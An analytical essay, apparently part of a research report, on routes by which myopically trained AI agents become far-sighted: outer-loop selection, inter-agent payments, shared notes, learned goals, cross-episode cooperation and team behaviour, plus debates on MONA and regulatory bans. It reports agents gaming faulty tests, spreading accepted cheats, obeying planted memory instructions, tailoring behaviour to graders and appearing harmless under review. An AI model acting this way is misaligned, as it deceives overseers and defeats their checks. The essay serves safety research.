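Suppose a company trains its agents on short episodes, then keeps whichever agent earned the most over a quarter. Training never rewards an agent for raising next month's earnings, but the company's choice favors agents that do. That choice is an outer loop, a process that selects among agents, settings or prompts by their results over many episodes.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. These are the rewards:

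| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current move and reduces the reward on the next move by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per move, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The agents in the test had a discount factor of 0, so each move was in effect its own episode. With ordinary training, they almost always learned to defect, as a myopic agent should.

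Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents together. After every few moves, it ranks them by their latest reward, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but now many of them cooperated. Cooperation was more common when the copying happened more often and in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual agent that cooperates and does well.

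An outer loop can have this effect if it optimizes over a longer horizon than the agents do. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over several moves, the agents cooperated only if that total covered more than one move. But population-based training led to cooperation even when it ranked the agents after every move. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous move too, so its latest reward tends to be higher.

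The same correlation can mislead an agent that has no outer loop. In three of five runs, Q-learning, a simple algorithm, kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, although its discount factor was also 0. It had mostly cooperated after cooperating and defected after defecting, so cooperation looked about as good as defection in its experience. Developers therefore can't assume that setting the discount factor to 0 makes an agent myopic.

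Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this with context swapping, which puts each agent in a different copy of the environment after every move. Suppose nine of ten agents defect and one cooperates. The cooperator takes over an environment where the last agent defected, so it earns −1, the lowest reward in the group. The agent that follows it earns 0.5. With swapping, cooperating helps a competitor, so the outer loop removes the cooperator instead of copying it. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, but cooperation still reached 20 percent in some cases with ten agents and copying after every move.

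Swapping failed in a more complicated test, a simulated news site. Showing an article there increased the user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less. Population-based training made the recommendations accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. These additional changes appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that stronger learners are better at exploiting what an outer loop rewards.

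Companies run outer loops all the time, through prompt tuning, A/B tests and decisions about which product to keep. If a company tries 32 prompts for a customer service agent and keeps the one whose customers spend the most over three months, it may pick a prompt that happens to make the agent discourage people from cancelling. One such choice carries at most five bits of information, equivalent to five yes-or-no answers. That is enough to select a strategy one of the prompts already produces, but not to build an elaborate one. Many rounds of rewriting and choosing prompts could produce much more elaborate strategies. Customers can also act as an outer loop that no single developer controls, by renewing their contracts with whichever agent made them the most money.

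A developer can block this route by selecting agents only on scores from within an episode. In an A/B test, giving each customer a random version on every visit would work like context swapping, because no version would benefit from its own earlier effects on a customer. But the company would no longer learn which version is better in the long run, which is often the purpose of the test. Developers could check for the problem by running their whole process, including the selection, on a task like the prisoner's dilemma above and seeing whether the agents start giving up reward now for reward later.

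### Payments between agents

Payments can also carry later results back to agents that never look ahead. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, designed a society of simple agents that each know how to make one kind of change to their environment. At every step the agents bid for the right to act. The highest bidder wins, pays the second-highest bid and makes its change. It then sells the new situation to whichever agent wins the next auction. Its profit is

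reward now + γ × highest bid at the next step − second-highest bid now.

The second-price rule comes from the Vickrey auction. An agent's bid determines whether it wins but not how much it pays, so its best bid is what winning is worth to it.

The main theorem states that a society with at least two agents of every kind has a Nash equilibrium in which every agent bids Q\*, the long-run value of its action to the whole society. At this equilibrium, no agent gains by changing only its own bid. The action with the highest Q\* wins each auction, so the society behaves like an optimal far-sighted agent, although each member only maximizes its profit from one trade.

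For example, suppose a product has to be designed, built and sold, a customer pays 100 at the end, and γ is 0.9.

| Step | Reward from the customer | Discounted price from the next agent | What winning is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 100 | None | 100 |
| Build | 0 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 90 |
| Design | 0 | 0.9 × 90 = 81 | 81 |

At first nobody pays for a design. Sales agents learn that a finished product brings in 100 and start bidding for finished products. Builders then learn that they can sell what they build, so they bid for designs, and designers learn that a design is worth 81. If other agents could earn 50 from a quick repair instead, the designers would outbid them, and the society would start a three-step project for the customer's payment of 100, even though the customer doesn't pay the designers.

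The prices at earlier steps reflect whatever the final reward measures, including its mistakes. Suppose a sales agent could collect 150 by falsifying the sales records, but only if the product has access to them. Building such a product would be worth 135 and designing it 121.50, so the agents that prepare the fraud would outbid the honest ones, and the group would carry out multi-step reward hacking even though each agent looks only one step ahead.

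The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but the agents may not find it. If acting is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, a bid of 100 from the first and 0 from the second is also an equilibrium. Duplicate agents help by adding competition. They also keep the two highest bids close together. When those bids are far apart, a seller can receive more than the buyer pays, and prices can drift away from real rewards, which Chang and colleagues call a market bubble.

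Their experiments were small. In one, the society had to move along a row of six positions to reach a reward at the far end. The best version with duplicates learned to pass the value of the reward back to the start, while societies without duplicates failed to find the best policy. In a two-room maze, a society with duplicates adapted faster than a single learner after the researchers moved the reward to a different goal.

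Chang and colleagues deliberately designed a far-sighted society. A marketplace of AI services could become one by accident if each service learned from what the next service paid for its work. An overseer can prevent this by paying a fixed fee, set before anyone sees what the work leads to. Approval is risky for the same reason if it is based on running the rest of a task and looking at the result. To check whether value is passing back to earlier steps, a developer could change the final reward in a test copy of the market, run it many times and see whether the bids for those steps change.

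### Notes, memory and shared records

An agent that forgets everything between sessions can still pursue the same goal for months if the goal is saved in a file. According to the survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026), language model agents often choose actions that make sense locally but lead away from the overall objective, and memory reduces this drift by storing explicit high-level goals. Each session might read the goal "double sales by December" in the file and work toward it to earn a good rating that day.

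Harmful instructions can persist in the same way. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested coding agents with instructions planted in the files they load or consult while working, such as instructions to leak login details, use tools without permission or favour a particular brand. Across two agent systems and four models, these instructions could influence an agent and persist across sessions. Agents rarely overwrote their own trusted files in response to outside text, so the more serious risk is an instruction that is already there, perhaps because an agent carelessly wrote it in an earlier session.

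Habits can pass through shared work even if nobody writes them down as instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat and to report a task they could not complete. Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

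Other agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. When the record showed a cheat marked "accepted", 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent when the record held only honest work. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, but the effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models and the two open models that Vaid tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat.

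Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. With 168 agents in each group, a difference that small could be due to chance.

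A new session seems to remove most of the habit if the notes don't contain the cheat, which is encouraging for bounded agents. But a shared record can expose agents to the cheat again. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds on one problem. When the agents moved to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

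The cheats helped with the current task, so these experiments don't show agents working towards a distant goal. But a shared record can act as an outer loop. Later agents copy work that was marked as accepted because it passed automatic checks, so a trick that passes the checks can spread through a project even though no agent is trying to spread it.

Catching cheats reduced later cheating but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. In one test, a single warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents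 cheated despite a warning.

Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might work better than labelling them, but Vaid leaves that to future research. For a long project, the overseer could also run a session twice, once with the inherited notes and once with a cleaned copy. If the agent behaves differently for reasons the overseer can't explain, the notes contain something they shouldn't.

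### Goals that outlast the episode

Developers can inspect files, but a goal that training has put into a model is much harder to find. Carlsmith describes two ways a model could come to care about results beyond the episode. It might learn such a goal before it understands how training works, like the model that learns to collect gold coins over all time instead of for ten minutes. Or training might favor the goal because a model with this goal will try to score well to protect it from further changes. In both cases the model would earn high reward within its episodes, and the developer would see little difference from the intended behavior.

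Nobody has measured how often training produces goals like these, but Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured a related tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied reward-seeking, which is how far a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader will reward. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing tasks and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other described the reverse. They then put both copies in a situation where finishing the task meant breaking a promise.

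The experiments used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models also did what the grader favored more often as training continued.

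The implications for bounded agents depend on why a model seeks its grader's approval. A model that values approval for its own sake may be what designers of myopic agents want, as long as it cares only about the current step. A model might instead seek approval to avoid being changed, so that it can pursue something else later. The test by Højmark and colleagues doesn't distinguish the two, because both models behave the same way while a grader is present. The test is therefore evidence that training can change what a model aims at, but not that the new aim extends beyond the episode.

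The effect may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3 but did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to try to predict which traits training will spread. The equation relates the change in a trait to how strongly the trait is associated with success. In a simulation, traits correlated with reward became more common during training. A long-term goal could spread this way if attempts that showed signs of it also happened to score well, even though the reward ignored everything after the episode.

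*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because thinking about reward helps in every environment while a narrower habit helps in only a few. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring the pressures toward such traits during real training. If it works well, developers could watch a worrying trait spread and change the training that favors it.

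A direct test for a beyond-episode goal would offer a model a choice between something small now and something large after the episode ends. In the gold coin example, a model that gives up one coin today for a hundred tomorrow has the wrong goal. But a model that recognized the test could take the one coin to avoid retraining. The method Højmark and colleagues used might help, because it changes what a model believes without mentioning the belief in the test. Researchers could teach two copies of the model opposite beliefs about whether an action has benefits in later episodes and see whether their choices differ.

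### Cooperation between episodes

An agent that cares only about the current episode might still act to benefit later ones. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Hubinger and Xu imagine a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it. They use not pressing it as a simple stand-in for deception, in which a model gives up reward now to get more later.

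Now suppose the agent in each episode knows that the agent in the previous one reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably did too, so it gets 0. The agent can't change its predecessor's choice, but it may treat its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor did, and so refrain. This reasoning, which philosophers call superrationality, would let a series of myopic agents cooperate without communicating.

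Uncertainty about the time could have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after episode 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which episode it is in expects to lose points by pressing if it thinks it has more than a 10 percent chance of being one of the later agents. Similarly, a model that can't tell training from real use might behave deceptively in both.

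Hubinger and Xu suggest giving agents a deliberately limited decision theory, which they call "dumb decision theory". Such an agent would defect against its own copies, ignore deals with agents it can't communicate with and never doubt which episode it is in. Standard causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, has some of these properties. But they expect an agent using it would change itself to reason differently, because agents that cooperate do better on many problems. One commenter thought giving an AI such specific limits would be about as hard as aligning it.

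Another commenter was more optimistic about current methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts individual actions, so it should teach reward-seeking agents to defect against their copies if developers include situations in training where they can do so. Selecting whole agents, as population-based training does, could teach them to cooperate.

The Q-learning runs in the prisoner's dilemma come closest to demonstrating this. The algorithm couldn't reason about its predecessors, but it kept cooperating because its past and present choices were correlated. Nobody appears to have shown a language model cooperating across training episodes by reasoning about its copies. A version of the button would be an easy way to test for this, as long as pressing it in one episode affected the reward in the next.

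### Behavior that appears only in the group

Testing each agent separately can also miss what the group will do. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Treating only the 27 out of 100 patients needed to reach the 95 percent target would raise the average to $1,445.

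Each team had eight programmers and a manager who divided the work. When teams of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, wrote programs to detect sepsis, the programs' detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than that of programs written by a single agent. For two other models the gap was about 35 points, and for the two least capable it was 5 points or less. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from its members' capability or from the same team's results on another task.

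Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, and when they saw that it was missing sick patients, they were less likely to fix it if the fault lay outside their own part. They were not secretly pursuing lower costs. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher among runs that were alike in testing, finding and fixing problems. Diffusion of responsibility was a weaker explanation for the news task, and the study covered only Claude models.

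A chain of episodes divides work over time instead of among teammates, but it could fail in the same way a team does. The agent in session 40 may notice that something from session 3 is unsafe and leave it alone because its task is to add a search box. This is nearly the opposite of far-sighted optimization, since no agent is looking after the final result. The failure still matters for bounded designs because their safety case often starts from the claim that each part is safe.

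Neither having agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to give one programmer the authority to fix any part of it. That remedy is awkward for bounded designs, which try to avoid making any one agent responsible for the final outcome. A developer could limit that programmer to checking and repairing the current version within one episode, but the programmer would still need to see the whole system. To detect the problem, developers have to test the complete system many times and look at its worst results as well as its average.

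### How well established each route is

| Route | What researchers have shown | Can it arise unintentionally? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection in an outer loop | Myopic agents act for later rewards in small simulations | Yes, through ordinary product testing |
| Payments between agents | A theorem, and experiments on small tasks | Possibly, in a market where services learn from prices |
| Notes and shared records | Planted instructions persist, and cheating spreads, in current language models | Yes |
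| Learned long-term goals | Arguments, plus indirect evidence from reward-seeking | Yes |
| Cooperation between episodes | Arguments, plus a simple version in Q-learning | Yes |
| Group behavior | Teams neglect safety more than single agents do | Yes, though so far without long-term goals |

The evidence is strongest for the simplest systems and the least far-sighted behavior. Krueger and colleagues and Chang and colleagues demonstrated long-term optimization, but in tiny environments. The cheating and neglect that Vaid and Srinivasan and colleagues found in capable language models occurred within a task. No experiment has followed myopically trained agents through a long project to see whether any of these routes makes them far-sighted.

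The routes can also combine. A company might save the notes from its 20 most profitable projects and give them to every new agent. It would be selecting the notes by results that arrived long after each episode ended, and the notes would carry whatever made those projects profitable, including tricks nobody noticed.

Outer loops probably deserve the most attention, because companies already use them and have commercial reasons to select for long-run results. Developers can inspect a selection rule, a price or a shared file without looking inside a model, but they can't rule out a learned goal this way, because a model with a goal about what happens after the episode could pass every test it recognized as a test.

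## Whether developers would accept the cost

The commercial pressure to select agents by their long-run results may also keep companies from building bounded agents. A developer that trains them has to pay skilled overseers, accept weaker performance, or both, while its competitors may do neither.

### What customers and laboratories want

Many of the results people want from AI take time. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that wants to be as profitable as possible in a year. The obvious way to get an AI to help is to train it to pursue that goal. Carlsmith adds that this is no reason to build an AI that cares about the state of the galaxies in the year five trillion. But an agent with a one-year horizon could still be dangerous, because it could gain a lot within that year by falsifying the company's accounts or making itself hard to replace.

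Safety training may pull in the same direction. If a user asks for help building a bomb, the developer wants the model to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. Carlsmith points out that developers want models to avoid contributing to harm long after a conversation ends, although they may train for this on short conversations. A model can learn to refuse without having a long-term goal, because an overseer can immediately penalize it for helping. But developers who train models to care about the distant future may also give them long-term goals they didn't intend.

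Managers have their own reason to hand over larger goals, which is that their attention is limited. A supporter of Drexler's bounded AI services compares this to running a pizza company. The owner can control the work of a few hundred employees, but this takes most of the owner's attention. With thousands, the owner has to let other people decide whom to hire and how to balance taste against health. An investor in many companies gives up managing them and mostly rewards the profitable ones. Someone with thousands of AI services may end up doing the same.

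Some of this demand doesn't require far-sighted agents. The same supporter suggests that a high-speed trading system could do all its learning before it starts trading, while people still have time to help choose the strategy. It could then optimize only the next number it outputs. This works if the strategy can stay fixed during trading, but a business plan usually has to change during the year.

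Developers are moving towards longer horizons. Farquhar and colleagues write that developers are training AI systems with longer horizons as the systems become more powerful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes the leading companies as increasingly focused on agents that plan and pursue goals across almost all the tasks people do. Anthropic stopped dividing one of its coding projects into short stages once a better model could work without them.

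Few people inside the laboratories seem to have resisted outcome-based training in order to keep agents myopic. One of MONA's authors recalled in 2025 that perhaps five to ten people at Google DeepMind, out of thousands, favored process-based training for safety reasons. Many people at OpenAI preferred outcome rewards, also for safety, because they worried that rewarding a model's written reasoning would make that reasoning less useful for detecting bad intentions. This objection doesn't apply if the overseer scores only the agent's actions.

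The MONA author didn't mind outcome rewards on short tasks with checkable answers, but was much more concerned about using them on long, vague tasks. There were already signs that laboratories would do so, but the author didn't consider this settled.

### The dispute over paying for MONA

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think the harm these systems can do is too limited to justify giving up good strategies that people can't understand. They want researchers to develop methods like MONA now, before anyone trains strongly superhuman AI.

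After the paper came out, one of its authors argued online with a more skeptical safety researcher about whether developers would adopt MONA. The author said developers could use it in production almost immediately, because it had been about as easy to run as ordinary reinforcement learning. But the team had not yet needed to define good approval for a realistic product, and nobody knew how large the alignment tax would be.

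The critic was thinking of AI systems that might speed up safety research twentyfold, and guessed that these wouldn't have hidden long-term reward hacking. The critic therefore thought laboratories should spend their alignment tax on other protections, such as using weaker models where possible, or on control, which means monitoring and restricting a model in case it is untrustworthy. The critic's advice would change if MONA's tax were tiny, or if there were decent evidence that MONA prevented hidden long-term hacking that would have catastrophic consequences.

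The critic also thought developers wouldn't need much persuading. If long-term optimization caused them trouble, they would obviously shorten the horizon, and small experiments in artificial settings wouldn't make them more likely to do so.

The MONA author disagreed for two reasons. Developers may see the trouble without recognizing its cause, so they may fix each failure separately and keep the long horizon. If they first try MONA only after problems arise, it will work badly because they won't have learned how to give useful approval. The author called this by far the biggest open question about MONA and believed nobody had tried to answer it.

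The second reason is stronger. Heath's best agent with learned approval, for example, never hacked but rarely did its task. A company that got this result during a crisis would probably abandon the method. This is a good argument for practicing now, but not for using MONA in products yet, and the author wasn't arguing for that.

By the end, the two were closer to agreement. The critic accepted that work on MONA could be valuable if it showed that one change in training prevents many failures that developers would otherwise patch one at a time. The critic also suggested that laboratories should reveal enough about their training for outsiders to notice when long horizons cause failures. The MONA author doubted that they would, because this would require a drastic increase in openness and conflict with security and business interests.

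### When the tax pays for itself

The MONA author described a case in which a company would gain from myopic training. Suppose ordinary training teaches a coding agent to leave out error checks because the program then runs faster. The developers would penalize this if they knew about it, but when the program later fails, they conclude that nobody can anticipate everything. An agent trained with MONA doesn't learn to leave out the checks, and the company eventually notices that its code causes far fewer bugs. That gives the company a commercial reason to switch to MONA, even if it never finds out what the first agent was doing.

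For example, suppose the ordinary agent completes 100 features a month and the myopic agent completes 90. Hidden faults later make 20 of the ordinary agent's features worthless, but 5 of the myopic agent's. That leaves 80 useful features from the ordinary agent and 85 from the myopic one, so the tax is negative. But the company's monthly count of completed features is still 10 percent lower with the myopic agent.

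To see the benefit, the company would have to trace each failure, perhaps months later, to the agent that wrote the code. Farquhar and colleagues could see a similar benefit in their coding experiment because they had withheld a set of good tests. A company often has no such tests, especially for work whose quality is hard to define.

The benefits of myopic training can outweigh its drawbacks only where agents are gaming the measure of success. It has no such advantage in Go, where the score is reliable. It also needs an overseer whose judgment doesn't have the same flaw as the measure.

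### A ban on long-term planning agents

If developers won't limit their agents to bounded episodes for fear of losing customers, governments could require all of them to do so. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes a rule of this kind. Cohen, who also designed the boxed agent BoMAI, wrote it with colleagues including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

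The proposal concerns "long-term planning agents", which are algorithms designed to make plans and to prefer those they expect to do more for a given goal over a long time horizon. Reinforcement learning agents with long horizons are the main example. Governments would forbid developers to build these agents above a certain level of capability and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

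The argument for a ban instead of safety tests is that tests may not work on the most capable agents. Giving an agent a real opportunity to escape human control is too dangerous, and a fake opportunity works only if the agent believes it is real. On a Center for AI Policy podcast recorded in September 2024, Cohen said that hundreds of papers could show such tricks working for years and still be irrelevant to the first agent that recognized it was being tested.

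Cohen also explained on the podcast how a ban might work. Regulators would list the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimate how much computation and training would produce them. Developers would not be allowed to build long-term planning agents with more than that. Systems that only imitate people would be exempt, because Cohen expects them to act no more competently than the people they imitate. Other countries could agree to similar limits by treaty, or lose access to the hardware. Governments would relax the ban once researchers knew how to make such agents safe.

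The ban would rule out some useful systems, such as agents that run a company or a trading desk without constant human involvement. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be "magnificent" and harmless, but says nobody knows how to build only that kind. An agent like BoMAI would probably remain legal, because its goal ends with the episode. But Cohen concedes that a boxed agent couldn't interact with the economy at high speed, which would be inconvenient for some uses.

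The definition may also cover too much. Drexler's planning service stops once it has delivered a plan, but it compares plans by how well they would achieve a client's distant goal, so the rule, read literally, applies to it. Yet the definition may miss an outer loop that selects short-episode agents by their long-term results, because nobody designed any of the agents to pursue those results.

A sharp legal limit is also a poor fit for a danger that increases gradually, because an agent just below the limit would be only slightly safer than one just above it. A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argued that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more it relies on outcomes, the longer the period over which it measures them, and the more of the world lies between the agent and those outcomes. The most extreme case would be an agent that takes many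 actions per second for years and learns from a company's stock price.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, objects to using training computation to decide which agents are dangerous. Training the language model Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual rule of thumb, and that figure is the same whether or not anyone uses the model to plan. A smaller model could plan much better by searching through many possible sequences of actions each time it runs, but a limit on training computation wouldn't count the computation used in that search.

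Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent can take in a row on its own. If experience shows that sequences of up to 99 actions have very low risk, regulators could allow 100, and so on. Such a rule would divide long work into bounded stretches, but it wouldn't change what developers train agents to pursue. An agent trained on yearly profit would still pursue profit over the whole year, and would have a reason to look harmless whenever it stopped for review.

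No law or standard appears to have adopted the ban by late 2026. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but this triggers duties such as technical documentation rather than a ban. President Biden's 2023 executive order also relied on training computation, and President Trump repealed it. California's SB 1047 dealt with severe harms such as mass casualties, and Cohen said it was hardly about losing control of AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

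The abstract of Cohen's March 2026 talk, *The loss of control of AI*, lists myopia, imitation of people and pessimism (judging each action by the worst result the agent considers plausible) as ways to remove an agent's incentive to take control. All three appear to make a system less capable, so Cohen expects countries will have to coordinate to prevent a race to the bottom.

### How Drexler's forecast has fared

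Governments would have less need for a ban if the industry were already moving towards bounded services, as Drexler suggested in 2019. Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, still agreed with much of Drexler's account but thought it had neglected foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Drexler's report had left Barnett picturing developers training a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. Barnett considered the omission forgivable because the report came out about two months before GPT-2.

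Barnett credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system acting as a unit. A critic replied in the discussion of Barnett's essay that these were all copies of a few models, with the same memories and largely the same values. Drexler had described a modular world of services that people could combine like ordinary products, but three big laboratories had each built one big model.

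Barnett answered that a general model isn't necessarily a unified one. GPT-4 was a bounded service, and its copies didn't work together towards long-term goals. The critic thought this had more to do with how companies chose to sell the model than with the model itself, and expected companies to move towards agents.

Companies have made that move and now sell agents that can do long tasks on their own. The supporter who used the pizza example had expected bounded services to reach human level a few months to a decade before AI with broad goals did. That would leave some time to use the services for safety work, but the supporter had little idea how hard that work would be.

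Drexler's picture of divided work has held up better, since Cursor and Anthropic have both divided projects among agents with different roles. Coordination problems in those projects also suggest that copies of a model don't automatically behave like one agent. But copies of one general model can fill all these roles, and developers often train such models on long tasks. Drexler's safety argument relied on developers optimizing each component only for its own bounded job, and dividing the work hasn't led them to do that.

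### What would make developers pay

A developer is most likely to accept myopic training if its disadvantages have been measured and are small. Researchers could train the same model with ordinary and myopic rewards on week-long jobs, then compare the results using a measure that neither method trained on. The comparison would also have to count the overseers' time. The MONA author suggested combining MONA with debate, or another way of helping the overseer, on a hard task with no reliable outcome reward. If the myopic agent did only a few percent worse, a company might accept the loss as it accepts the cost of testing its products, but few companies would voluntarily use an agent that did half as well.

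Developers might accept a larger tax after visible failures, as long as they traced those failures to the long horizon. Suppose an agent that manages purchasing spends two months steering contracts to a supplier that inflates its performance figures. The company could ban that supplier and leave the training alone. If it retrained the agent with a shorter horizon and the behavior disappeared, it would have a much better reason to adopt the shorter horizon. Customers who had lost money might also demand the safer version, though the company would first have to tell them what had gone wrong.

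If using bounded episodes still puts a company at too great a disadvantage to do it alone, a rule would have to bind its competitors too, including those in other countries. *Keep the Future Human* argues that rivals need strong verification and enforcement to be sure nobody is cheating. It favors hard limits on computation, because computing power is much easier to control than the abilities of software.

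A limit on computation does not by itself give developers a reason to choose bounded agents over far-sighted ones, because it restricts both equally. Regulators could allow more computation for systems whose rewards stop at the end of a short episode. They would then have to inspect how each company trains its agents and how it chooses among them afterwards, which is much harder than counting chips.
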